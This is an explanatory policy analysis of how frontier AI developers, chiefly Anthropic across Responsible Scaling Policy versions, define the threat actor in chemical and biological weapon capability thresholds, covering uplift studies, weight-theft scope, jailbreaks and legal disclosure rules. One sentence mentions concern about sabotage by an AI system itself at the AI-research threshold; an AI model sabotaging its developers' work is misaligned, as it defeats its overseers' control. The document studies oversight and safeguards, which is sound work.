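# How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have redefined the threat actor in their biological and chemical capability thresholds

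## What does a threat-actor definition do in a capability threshold?

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer says which model abilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have them. All three companies address the danger that a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Policy documents often group these weapons with radiological and nuclear weapons under the abbreviation CBRN.

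How much a model helps depends on who is asking. A first-year student may learn a great deal from an answer that tells a microbiology professor nothing new, and may have no use for one that the professor would find valuable. A company that wants to define how much help is too much therefore has to pick a person or group to measure against, called the threat actor. The companies have variously picked novices with some science training, experts, people with few resources and state programs, and each company has revised its choice since 2023. Such a revision can bring an unchanged model under stronger safeguards or release it from them.

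### From a capability to a safeguard

*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three companies belong, compares several ways to draw a line between acceptable and dangerous models. A developer can cap the computing power used in training, which is easy to count but only loosely related to danger. It can also set a maximum acceptable probability of some harm, which is closer to what people care about but very hard to estimate. For biological risks, most developers have settled on something in between, called a capability threshold. It describes a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model reaches it.

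Under version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), every model starts with a default set of protections called ASL-2 (AI Safety Level 2). Staff check whether a new model is notably more capable than the last one they tested in full, which means either a fourfold rise in "effective compute" (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and prompting. If it is, they thoroughly test a version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, since an attacker might steal the model or talk it out of refusing. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the model falls far enough below the threshold. Unless the company can show that it does, it treats the threshold as crossed.

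Crossing the CBRN threshold requires two sets of ASL-3 protections. The first covers deployment. Anthropic must layer filters and refusals, have testers try to break them, monitor use, fix the protections quickly when someone gets past them, and give less restricted versions only to vetted users. The second protects the model's weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run the model without Anthropic's filters. If Anthropic cannot meet these standards immediately, it may use interim measures that give the same assurance. If it cannot do that either, it must withdraw the model or, where the problem is security, delete the weights.

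The choice of threat actor affects how strong security must be as well as when it is required. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard did not cover theft by state programs that specifically target the company or by roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Anthropic reasoned that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these actors' ability to do harm. That is sensible if a model that helps novices gives little help to states. But in October 2024 Anthropic had not yet written the higher thresholds that such testing would need, so the exemption rested on a judgment about sophisticated actors that the policy gave no settled way to check.

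### One definition taken apart

Anthropic has replaced version 2.0 several times, and the latest version it lists is 3.4, in force since July 2026. The 2024 wording is still a useful example because it covers most of the relevant choices in two sentences. Under that wording, a model crosses the CBRN threshold if it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" (science, technology, engineering or mathematics) to obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons. To judge this, Anthropic compares what attackers could achieve with full access to the model and with the online resources of 2023. It assumes that the attackers have funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start.

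On skill, Anthropic gives an undergraduate STEM degree as its example of a basic background, which covers a lot of people. Researchers recruiting participants need a narrower definition. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study of how much a model helps non-experts plan attacks. For the biological part, participants needed at least one completed college-level course in a subject such as microbiology, and anyone who had finished a major or minor in the life sciences was excluded. A recent biology graduate could therefore count as a novice under Anthropic's wording but be too skilled for Amazon's study. The study set no minimum for the nuclear part, because introductory physics courses teach little about weapons design.

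Definitions mention the threat actor's money and time only briefly, but both affect how much a model can help. Someone with a year can fail, read, and try again, so a model that saves a few weeks adds little. For the same person with only a month, those weeks might determine whether they succeed. Anthropic names no sum of money, which leaves open how much training or specialist help the actor could pay for. The more of this evaluators allow, the less a model can add.

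The baseline is whatever the actor is assumed to have without the model, and the extra that the model provides is its uplift. Anthropic fixed the baseline at 2023 to see how much risk the current generations of models were creating. The alternative is to compare each model with the best tools available at the time. Suppose, for illustration, that every yearly release improves a novice's abilities by a tenth. Each release then adds only 10 percent over the previous year's tools, but the fifth puts the novice 61 percent above the starting year, since 1.1 to the fifth power is about 1.61. A moving baseline would hide that cumulative increase. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same case for a fixed year, though it also warns that a fixed year may become too rigid as the surrounding world changes. Anthropic conceded that its comparison is hard to carry out. OpenAI's 2025 wording uses a different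 baseline year, 2021.

Version 2.0 covers all four CBRN categories and does not distinguish known weapons, which use agents that others have already described, from novel ones, which need a new or significantly altered agent. The policy's summary table and detailed appendix differ slightly on how much of the job the model must help with. In the table, the novice must be able to make or obtain a weapon "and deploy" it, but the appendix uses "or" instead of "and". Read literally, the table covers only models that help from beginning to end, while the appendix also covers models that help with a single stage.

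Anthropic's definition includes no measure of severity, such as a number of casualties. The company presumably did not mean a weapon that could injure only one person, since its policy as a whole is about catastrophic harm. Google DeepMind's threshold, as the Forum quoted it in May 2025, is more explicit and refers to a "mass casualty event". Gupta and colleagues limited their study to attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. Anthropic admitted that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It kept a confidential list of CBRN capabilities that would call for stronger measures, and planned to share it with government AI safety institutes and the Forum. The list may well specify how severe the harm must be, but outsiders cannot check.

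Whether help counts depends on the word "significantly". The Forum observes that every company has some equivalent, such as "meaningful" or "material", which developers must interpret for themselves. Gupta and colleagues tried to replace the adjective with a rule. Experts who did not know which participants had used the model scored the plans. Uplift counted as material only if, on at least one measure, the improvement was statistically significant at the 5 percent level after correction for multiple comparisons and amounted to at least a tenth of the scoring scale. It had to hold both when people wrote a plan with the model from the start and when they used the model to revise a plan they had already written. The one-tenth cutoff is also a choice, but other people can see and dispute it. The rule applies only to written plans, and the Forum notes that information alone may not get anyone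 past the need for a laboratory and materials.

### Why a more skilled actor is neither stricter nor looser

How demanding a threshold is depends as much on the task as on the actor's skill. Thresholds therefore can't be ranked by skill alone, since one about experts may be more or less demanding than one about novices.

A well-indexed manual is enough to help a professional mechanic replace a gearbox. Someone who has never opened the hood of a car needs far more: instructions in the right order, explanations of what the parts look like, and above all a way to catch mistakes they wouldn't notice themselves. If the mechanic wants to design a kind of gearbox nobody has built, the manual is no use, and an assistant can help only by contributing something that both the mechanic and the manual lack.

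The same holds for weapons. Helping an expert with a known weapon requires little capability from a model, since the expert can supply most of the knowledge and will spot bad advice. Helping a novice with the same weapon requires more. Helping an expert with a novel weapon may require the most, because the model has to add to what specialists already know. If models improve generally, they would tend to reach these levels in that order. So a threshold that specifies an expert could be the first or the last that a developer's models cross, depending on the weapon.

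Microsoft's framework, for example, has three levels, all of which include help for an expert, according to the Forum's quotation of it. The lowest level covers some assistance on a known threat for an expert. The middle level covers meaningful uplift on a novel threat for an expert, or on a known threat for a person with a STEM education. The highest covers help on a highly dangerous novel threat for an expert, and a significant lowering of barriers on a known threat for a low-skilled person.

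Gupta and colleagues leave skilled people out of their study for two reasons. Such people can already plan an attack without a model, so including them would confuse their existing ability with the model's contribution. They also read most frameworks as being about people who become dangerous only because of the model. Both reasons are persuasive for known weapons but much weaker for novel ones, since a doctorate does not enable anyone to make a weapon that does not yet exist. Gupta and colleagues also exclude people with no relevant training, who in their view could not turn instructions into action. That judgment depends on how good the instructions are, so it may need revisiting as models improve.

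A model needs to do little to help an expert make a known weapon, but the expert also has little room to improve, and whether the uplift looks significant depends on how one measures it. Suppose a model raises an expert's chance of success from 60 to 66 percent and a novice's from 1 to 5 percent (the figures are invented). The expert gains more percentage points, six against four, but the novice's chance grows fivefold and the expert's by a tenth. There are also far more novices than experts. Anthropic relied on this point when it justified its 2024 threshold by saying that the capability could greatly increase the number of people able to cause such damage.

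### An invented grid

The effect of the actor is easiest to see when the model is held fixed. The following example is invented, and its three models don't represent real ones.

Tutor gives thorough help. It can guide a beginner through a long procedure and fill gaps in knowledge for an expert who works alone and must go outside their specialty. Aide gives quick, terse answers that save trained people a lot of time but don't help anyone who doesn't know what to ask. Designer proposes agents that no one has described before, which is useful only to people with the staff and equipment to test them. The table shows where each model gives significant uplift.

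| Threat actor | Known weapon | Novel weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Tutor | None |
| Expert working alone | Tutor and Aide | None |
| Well-resourced team | Aide | Designer |
| State program | None | Designer |

Suppose a company's threshold concerns novices and known weapons. Tutor crosses it and gets the stronger safeguards, but Aide and Designer do not. If the company changes only "novice" to "expert", Aide crosses as well. If it writes "well-resourced team" instead, Aide still crosses but Tutor does not, because the team has a specialist for each step and needs no teacher. With "state program", no model crosses, because a state has enough people and time to manage without the time Aide saves. The pattern reverses in the column for novel weapons, where Designer crosses only if the threshold names one of the stronger actors. Only they can use what Designer offers, and even they don't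 already know it.

A commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a LessWrong post about version 2.0 of the real policy, suggested that the new CBRN threshold might leave out moderately sophisticated non-state actors. It would miss a model like Aide, which is useful to people with training but explains too little to help a novice. Version 2.0 had no other CBRN threshold to cover such a model. Anthropic later added one for state programs, but a wide gap remains between the two.

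The size of the gap in practice is less clear. General-purpose models tend to get better at explaining, troubleshooting and scientific reasoning together, so a model like Aide might be followed within months by one that novices could use too. In that case, the choice of actor would mostly determine when companies add safeguards. The gap would last longer for a specialised scientific model, or for a company that already has strong safeguards on one group of models and must decide which newer models need more.

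### The actor in law

The law now requires some developers to explain changes of this kind, but gives them little guidance on which actor to choose. Under California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a large frontier developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute doesn't define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out, so a company might argue that a new description of the threat actor merely clarifies the old one. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon and so contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident, but it doesn't specify who receives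 that assistance. The law does set a kind of baseline by excluding information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary route to compliance with the AI Act, is stricter about explanations. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must attach to every update a changelog of how and why the framework changed. On CBRN, the Code refers only to "malicious actors", without specifying their skill or resources, and counts both lower barriers to entry and greater potential impact as risks. Signatories do have to specify threat actors when they set their security goal, but those are the people who might steal the model.

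## How did Anthropic come to name novices and state programs?

Anthropic issued the first four versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy before SB 53 became law, so any obligation to explain the changes between them could come only from its own rules. In version 2.0, Anthropic committed to publishing each new version before it took effect and listing the differences in a changelog, but not to giving reasons. It gave reasons for some changes but not others. Its reasons for settling on novices are among the hardest to find, and the clearest statement of them is in a 2025 note about employees stealing models.

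### 2023: no fixed actor

In version 1.0, which took effect in September 2023, ASL-3 referred both to dangerous models and to the protections they needed. The label covered any model that would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm" by "proliferating capabilities, lowering costs, or enabling new methods of attack". Catastrophic harm meant, for example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The baseline for the increase in risk was what people could already learn from sources such as search engines and textbooks. The definition did not specify who was using the model.

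The three mechanisms would help different people. Spreading a capability would mostly help people who couldn't make a weapon before. Lower costs would help those who already could, but only with more money or time. A new method of attack would mainly help people with the skill and equipment to try it. Anthropic didn't match mechanisms to people in this way, but its wording could cover all three groups, so the invented models Tutor, Aide and Designer could each have counted as ASL-3.

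Anthropic expected AI systems to first raise the risk from "non-state attackers", including hackers, terrorists and industrial spies, but the definition itself was not limited to them. The forecast left out about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing, which Anthropic planned to consider, along with states, at higher levels. It sorted people by their backing and ignored their skill, so a lone student and a terrorist cell with a trained microbiologist fell into the same group. One would expect hackers and industrial spies to steal a model rather than build a weapon with it, so Anthropic seems to have used a single list for both threats. In its announcement of the same day, Anthropic (2023) gave "terrorists or state actors" as examples of people who might create bioweapons with a model, although the policy left states for higher levels.

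Anthropic's description of ASL-4, which it called an early guess, again did not specify who would misuse the model. At that level, AI might have become the main source of national security risk in some area, such as biological weapons, or releasing a model without safeguards might cause millions of deaths. The description mentioned states as potential thieves, saying that stealing an ASL-4 model should be prohibitively costly even for them. Anthropic expected the final version to look very different and promised to define ASL-4 evaluations before it first trained an ASL-3 model.

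Anthropic left the question of the actor open on purpose. In an appendix, it planned to work out "which actors, with what goals" might attempt which kind of attack, how likely each attack was and how bad the result would be. It would then decide which model abilities made those threats unacceptably worse, and design tests to give early warning. Biosecurity experts would help through a written report and a series of workshops. Anthropic also considered experiments that would give the model to some participants and withhold it from others. The participants would have about as much expertise as real threat actors, so Anthropic would first have to decide who those actors were.

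### 2024: the novice

In version 2.0, of October 2024, Anthropic chose novices, meaning people with a basic STEM background and no specialised expertise. Evaluators can recruit novices, but they could hardly recruit "non-state attackers". The change also removed two of the three mechanisms. A model that only lowers costs for trained people, as Aide does, or gives them a new method, as Designer does, no longer counts unless a novice could use it too.

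Anthropic also changed the baseline, though less obviously. In version 1.0, it had excluded other advanced AI systems from the baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom" in which each company excuses its own dangerous model by pointing to a rival's. Version 2.0 sets the baseline at "2023-level online resources" without that exclusion. Since Claude 2 and its competitors were online in 2023, a strict reader could include them. The difference is probably small, because Anthropic had judged that those models posed no significant risk of catastrophe, and because a fixed year excludes later, stronger models.

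Anthropic gave no reason for choosing novices in either its changelog or *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). It used the changelog to describe what it considered the most notable changes, often with reasons. For instance, it explained that it had demoted its old threshold for autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help) because it no longer believed that the capability, at the level first considered, required ASL-3 protections. But the changelog has no entry on the CBRN actor. Its entry on "which actors are in and out of scope" concerns actors who might steal a model. In the announcement, the threshold covers help for "someone with a basic technical background", but Anthropic doesn't explain why it chose that person.

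The policy's summary table comes closest to giving a reason. Beside its point about the number of people who could cause such damage, Anthropic wrote that there was "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". Together these points explain why it is dangerous to help novices, but not why help for a trained person should fall outside the threshold, or why the line should run at a basic STEM background rather than, say, a doctorate in an unrelated field. Anthropic said its choice of capabilities in general was informed by commissioned research reports, discussions with experts and forecasters, public research, and conversations with other companies, but it did not report what it learned from them about threat actors. The expert work that Anthropic planned in 2023 may well include a fuller argument, but the published documents don't.

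Readers had to work out the consequences for themselves. In the discussion under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, one commenter responded to a claim that the new policy as a whole was weaker and vaguer. The commenter agreed about several other parts but thought the CBRN threshold was "not really" weaker, except that it might no longer cover moderately sophisticated non-state actors. The two texts support that suspicion. A terrorist cell with a trained microbiologist clearly fits the 2023 wording about non-state attackers but not the 2024 wording about groups without specialised expertise.

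One rule in version 2.0 could narrow the gap but would not close it. Before concluding that a model is safely below a threshold, Anthropic must make a compelling case that it has mapped the most likely and consequential combinations of actor and attack, and that it has not overlooked any that carries substantial risk. The rule applies separately to each threshold, and the CBRN threshold was about novices. A model that helped only experts could therefore pass the test as written, even if an evaluator took the rule as a reason to consider skilled groups as well.

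### March 2025: the state program

In version 2.1, Anthropic kept the 2024 wording, named that threshold CBRN-3, and added a higher one, CBRN-4. A model reaches CBRN-4 if it can "substantially uplift CBRN development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs (with relevant expert teams)". The examples are "novel weapons design, substantially accelerating existing processes, or dramatic reduction in technical barriers". Under the working definition, the model must enable a team with "skills equivalent to entry-level PhD biologists" to "approximate the capabilities of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team".

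The examples closely resemble the three mechanisms of 2023: new weapons, faster work and lower barriers. However, these now counted only when a state program benefited. Designer would probably cross the new threshold, while Aide, which saves time for trained people outside government, would still cross neither threshold.

The two sentences describe slightly different actors. The first describes a state program that already employs experts. The second mentions a state program only as the standard the team must reach, and a wealthy private group could also hire recent PhD graduates. If evaluators follow the second sentence, CBRN-4 covers some of the non-state groups that CBRN-3 leaves out, but only when a model raises them to the level of a world-class program. A model that took such a team halfway there might be extremely dangerous and still not meet the threshold. The working definition also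 deals only with biology, although the threshold includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. CBRN-4 lacks the baseline year and time limit that CBRN-3 has, so evaluators must decide for themselves what the team could have done without the model, and how quickly.

Anthropic expected a model at CBRN-4 to need the ASL-4 Deployment and Security Standards, which it had not yet written. It planned to add details in a later update, and promised to specify the safeguards for any threshold before it trained or deployed a model that reached it. An entry on AI research in the same document indicates that ASL-4 security would have to protect against theft by state-level adversaries.

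Anthropic said version 2.1 was meant to clarify which capabilities would require more than ASL-3, and it called the changes minor on its page of policy updates. It did not explain why the actor should be a state, or why a moderately resourced one. A plausible guess is that the richest programs can already do most of what a model could help with, while the poorest lack the laboratories to use that help.

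The documents offer better evidence on why Anthropic needed an upper threshold at all. Version 2.0 required every model that needed ASL-3 to be tested again against higher thresholds, which did not yet exist. The need for them was becoming urgent. Anthropic later recalled acknowledging, when it launched Claude Sonnet 3.7, that models in the near future might warrant ASL-3. CBRN-4 also gave Anthropic a way to check its reason for leaving theft by states outside the scope of ASL-3 security, which was that the model would not "meaningfully" help them do harm. The check is imperfect, because a model could help a state meaningfully without providing the "substantial" uplift that CBRN-4 requires.

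In the same update, Anthropic formally dropped its 2023 promise to define each level's evaluations by the time it developed models at the level below. It argued that capability thresholds do not naturally come in discrete levels, so the promise added needless complexity. Instead, it would reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In 2026, Anthropic replaced CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 with CB-1 and CB-2.

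### May 2025: who might steal the model

Version 2.2 took effect six weeks later, on May 14. It left both CBRN definitions unchanged but revised the list of people against whom Anthropic must protect a model's weights. The policy treats the person who steals a model separately from the person who uses it to make a weapon, though they can be the same person. A third person may modify the model before the weapon-maker uses it. Since version 2.0, Anthropic has allowed in its tests for the possibility that someone steals a model, or fine-tunes it through Anthropic's own products, and improves it with techniques available to a "moderately resourced group". The novice in CBRN-3 doesn't have to be able to do any of that.

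| Version | Whom the weapons threshold concerns | Which thieves ASL-3 security may fail to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | No fixed actor, though Anthropic expected non-state attackers first | States and other advanced attackers willing to bear significant expense |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | People with basic STEM backgrounds | State programs that specifically target Anthropic, about ten groups with state-level resources, and highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control |
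| 2.1 (March 2025) | The same, plus moderately resourced state programs | The same |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | The same | The same, plus all other insiders under a state's control and every "sophisticated" insider |

Anthropic's policy distinguishes basic from sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process model weights. A basic insider has no access, while a sophisticated insider has lasting access or can request it for a limited time. The standard in version 2.1 covered an employee with such access who wanted to sell the weights to a criminal gang, as long as no state was involved. Version 2.2 excludes that employee, even if the attempt is clumsy. Anthropic did not say how many employees have this access or can request it, or which systems count as processing the weights.

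Anthropic had already planned to restrict the access of the employees whom the new footnote calls sophisticated. In a non-binding description of its future security, dated October 2024, it said it intended to remove lasting high-level access to the weights and to grant temporary access only with a justification and a colleague's approval. Anthropic could still adopt them, and in the footnote it committed to strengthening its protections further as it prepared for higher security levels. But to meet ASL-3, it no longer had to show that these measures would stop a determined employee.

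Anthropic did give a reason for this revision. It wrote in the changelog that the danger at CBRN-3 comes from "large numbers of users having access to unguarded models", which a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause than theft. Anthropic describes the most worrying universal jailbreaks as techniques that defeat the safeguards and extract accurate, detailed answers to most questions in a field. It thought employees added little to the risk because only a relatively small number might be capable of stealing the model. Anthropic dealt separately with the threshold for automating AI research, where the main worry is sabotage by the AI system itself and theft matters less.

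This is the clearest explanation of the novice threshold in any of the four versions. If the danger comes from the number of potential attackers, it makes sense to define the threshold by the largest group of them, and the few who are already skilled matter less. The argument is consistent with the 2024 remark about the "number of actors". But Anthropic may have chosen novices for another reason, since it wrote this explanation seven months later to justify something else.

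Suppose a jailbreak spreads to a million users and one in 100,000 of them wants to build a weapon. Ten would-be attackers then have an unguarded model. If a thief keeps the weights or sells them to a single buyer, only one group has an unguarded model, so on these invented figures Anthropic is right to worry more about the jailbreak. But a thief who posts the weights online gives them to everyone. Anthropic can fix a jailbreak, and ASL-3 requires it to do so promptly, but it cannot recall a published file. The small number of employees with access makes theft less likely, but it does not limit the damage a single theft can do. Anthropic itself wrote in 2023 that a stolen ASL-3 model would carry "a significant risk of catastrophe via weaponized misuse".

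An employee who steals the weights for money or for a government has good reason to keep them private, and few novices own the hardware to run a frontier model. Both facts support Anthropic's argument, but it also needs an estimate of how often stolen weights would become public, which the changelog does not give. The argument also depends heavily on which actors CBRN-3 covers, so the choice of actor helped to justify weaker protection against theft by employees. If CBRN-3 had covered skilled terrorist groups, a single sale of the weights to one would have been a central case, and the employee who might make that sale would have been much harder to leave out.

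The timing also drew criticism. On May 22, eight days after the change, Anthropic announced that it was releasing Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution. The next day, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt welcomed the new protections in a short forum post (*Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, 2025) but objected to "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute so you can meet requirements".

The dates support "last minute", but "quietly" is only partly fair. Anthropic listed the change publicly, though as a "minor revision", and explained it at greater length than it had ever explained the choice of novices. The claim about motive is an inference, and testing it would require knowing whether Anthropic's security would have met the version 2.1 standard. The changelog doesn't include that information. In it, Anthropic defended the exclusion on its merits but didn't explain why it made the change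 that week.

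## Why did Anthropic rewrite its upper threshold in 2026?

Anthropic left its policy unchanged for nine months after May 2025, then replaced its upper weapons threshold twice in the next three months. Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, replaced CBRN-4, which referred to state programs, with a threshold about expert-backed teams. Version 3.3, in effect from May 26, redefined that threshold around the world-leading specialist such a team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic called the May change a clarification, while outside reviewers said it raised the threshold. The reviewers are closer to the truth, although the change also lowered the threshold in one respect.

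### From state programs to scarce specialists

CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 differed mainly in who was using the model. Since version 3.0, the two thresholds have also differed in the kind of weapon, with the lower one covering "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons and the upper one covering "novel" ones. Anthropic calls these thresholds CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards.

CB-1 still concerns novices, applying to models that can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", and the example is still an undergraduate STEM degree. The model must now help them both make or obtain a weapon and deploy it, whereas the earlier wording was inconsistent about whether both were required. Anthropic added a severity condition, "serious potential for catastrophic damages", and removed the 2023 baseline and the assumption that attackers have funding and up to a year. These changes probably matter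 little in practice, because Anthropic now applies CB-1 protections to new frontier models by default.

The new names also reflect a narrower scope, since radiological and nuclear weapons no longer have a threshold. Anthropic does not explain the omission in the policy or its changelog. A model that helped a state program design a nuclear weapon could have crossed CBRN-4 but cannot cross CB-2. The nearest substitute is a threshold for models that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic lists weapons development among the fields it has in mind, but for now tests only for the automation of AI research.

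Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) contains the first form of CB-2, and its changelog lists no change to the weapons thresholds since version 3.0. A model crossed CB-2 if it could "significantly help threat actors" create or obtain, and deploy, weapons with potential for damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The policy's example of a threat actor was a moderately resourced team with expert backing. CBRN-4 had been ambiguous about private groups, but a private group with scientists now clearly qualified, and a state program still could. But CB-2 also set a minimum severity, which CBRN-4 had not, and set it so high that a weapon capable of killing millions of people, as COVID-19 did, would not have been enough.

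Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the threshold wording introduced in version 3.3. A model crosses CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is currently the main barrier to developing novel weapons. This means a well-resourced team could use the model for everything from designing the agent to releasing it, without having to recruit one of the few world-leading specialists.

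Anthropic put much of the definition into four footnotes. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top international programs. The "small number" of specialists might be hundreds. "Otherwise" might mean a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The weapons are those that could cause events "comparable to or worse than" COVID-19.

| | CBRN-4 (March 2025) | CB-2 (February 2026) | CB-2 (May 2026) |
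|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological | Chemical and biological |
| Actor | Moderately resourced state programs | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams | Well-resourced teams, for example with millions of dollars |
| Skill without the model | Expert teams, or entry-level PhD biologists in the working definition | Expert backing | Recent PhDs, but no world-leading specialist |
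| Help required | Substantial uplift | Significant help | Substitution for the specialist |
| Work covered | Developing weapons | Creating or obtaining weapons, and deploying them | Everything from designing an agent to deploying it |
| Minimum severity | None stated | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 |
| Baseline | None stated | None stated | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |

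The step from "moderately resourced" to "well-resourced" is smaller than it sounds. Ten scientists at $150,000 a year cost $1.5 million, so $3 million would pay such a team for two years, excluding equipment. Anthropic adds that it means teams that would be realistic for actual threat actors. A bigger change is that the team became part of the test in May, whereas in February it was only an example and evaluators could consider anyone.

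In some ways the May wording returns to CBRN-4, whose working definition also started from a team of new PhDs. CBRN-4 required the model to bring that team close to the level of a world-class team, whereas the model now has to replace only one world-class person, which is presumably easier.

The biggest change was in the kind of help the threshold covers, from "significant help" to substitution for specialists. A model can give significant help to varying degrees and in many ways, such as saving time, catching errors or suggesting a better design, while substitution is closer to all or nothing. A model that lets a team's existing specialists work twice as fast has helped them a great deal without replacing anyone. One of Anthropic's examples for CBRN-4 was "substantially accelerating existing processes", and the current definition has no counterpart to it.

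Singling out specialists makes sense because their help is hard to get. Suppose that 300 people in the world have the necessary knowledge and that each has a 99.9 percent chance of refusing to help (both figures are invented). Even a team that could approach all of them would have only about a 26 percent chance of finding a collaborator (1 − 0.999^300 ≈ 0.26), and it would run a high risk of getting caught. A model that could do the specialist's part would remove this obstacle for every team with access to it.

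Anthropic has moved the 2023 baseline from the novice threshold to the upper one. The baseline still rules out comparisons with a rival's newer model, although the footnote now explicitly includes the AI models of 2023.

Anthropic lowered the minimum severity from far beyond COVID-19 to roughly its level. This broadened the threshold for biological weapons, whereas the change in the kind of help narrowed it. The lower minimum may make no difference for chemical weapons, because chemical agents do not spread from person to person and it is hard to see how one weapon could have the consequences of a pandemic. CB-2 is therefore mostly a biological threshold, despite its name. For example, if a model helped a well-funded team design a new chemical weapon that could kill ten thousand people, the model would fall short of CB-2 on severity, and it would not cross CB-1 either if novices couldn't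 use its help.

### What crossing CB-2 triggers

Anthropic had expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 protections. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the policy institute GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0 replaced that arrangement before ASL-4 standards had appeared in the policy. Anthropic says that listing controls for future capability levels proved "overly rigid". It now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make about risk, and the actors that argument should cover.

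The policy sets out two responses to each threshold, one that Anthropic plans to carry out whatever its competitors do and one that it recommends for the whole industry. For CB-2, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses, chosen to cover the most likely routes to a novel weapon. It also plans to identify the most worrying of these routes, develop policies for early detection and response, and share them with policymakers.

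The industry-wide recommendation is much more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that its model will not make threat actors significantly more likely to cause this kind of harm, whether they use its products or steal the weights. Even well-funded, well-staffed attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security roughly at SL4, the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a US research organisation. A developer at SL4 should be able to stop most standard operations by the world's most capable state hackers. Anthropic adds that the right level depends on the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible regime that enforces the recommendations.

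Anthropic justifies the split by pointing to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would determine the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore says it cannot commit to the recommendations on its own. The argument works better for pausing than for security. Stronger security for Anthropic's model weights makes them harder to steal whatever its rivals do. It is less useful if thieves can take an equally capable model from someone else, and it costs money and slows research, but it does not require Anthropic to stop developing frontier models.

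The difference between the plan and the recommendation is especially important for the actor in CB-2. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the scope of ASL-3 security on the grounds that the danger lay in large numbers of users. That reason does not apply at CB-2, where the danger comes from a small number of well-funded teams, so an employee who sells the weights to one of them is a central case. "At least as strong as" sets only a minimum, and Anthropic may exceed it. But Anthropic designed that minimum with a different attacker in mind, and it recommends a higher standard at CB-2 than at CB-1.

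Wider filters are also difficult to build. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* warns that sophisticated actors can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Filters against known weapons can concentrate on known agents, but filters against novel weapons have to deal with questions that legitimate biologists ask every day, so each extension risks blocking useful work. Anthropic therefore has a reason to be careful about declaring that a model has crossed CB-2.

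The firmest promises in the current policy depend on Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, not on CB-2. Anthropic commits to delaying development in certain circumstances, for instance when it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That commitment applies only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by the AI research threshold. The requirement for outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report uses the same definition. A model could therefore cross CB-2 without triggering either provision. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, which leaves the decision to its judgment at the time.

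Anthropic must disclose its conclusions in a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must discuss whether its models have crossed the thresholds and, where relevant, whether the company meets the corresponding standards. It must also include notable departures from the protections Anthropic has described. These disclosures can be frank. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that the August Risk Report revealed an 11-month lapse in the company's bioweapon filters. The lapse also shows a risk in relying on extending existing protections, since a company can have strong filters and fail to apply them everywhere.

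The plan and the recommendation are the same in version 3.4 as in version 3.1, so Anthropic's May rewrite of CB-2 affected only which models would trigger them.

### The reasons on record

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic said it wanted to keep what had worked, improve the policy where necessary, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Together with the collective action argument, these aims explain why Anthropic replaced a unilateral promise of ASL-4 with a plan and a recommendation. They don't explain why it changed the threat actor, because the same reasoning would apply equally well to a threshold about state programs.

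Anthropic was still worried about states. Its post on Fable 5 cited a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. The current policy still mentions users "backed by top-tier states", but in its recommendation for automated research, not the one for weapons. Anthropic may have found it more useful to define the actor by skill and money, since an evaluator can infer little about either from the label "state program", but this is a guess.

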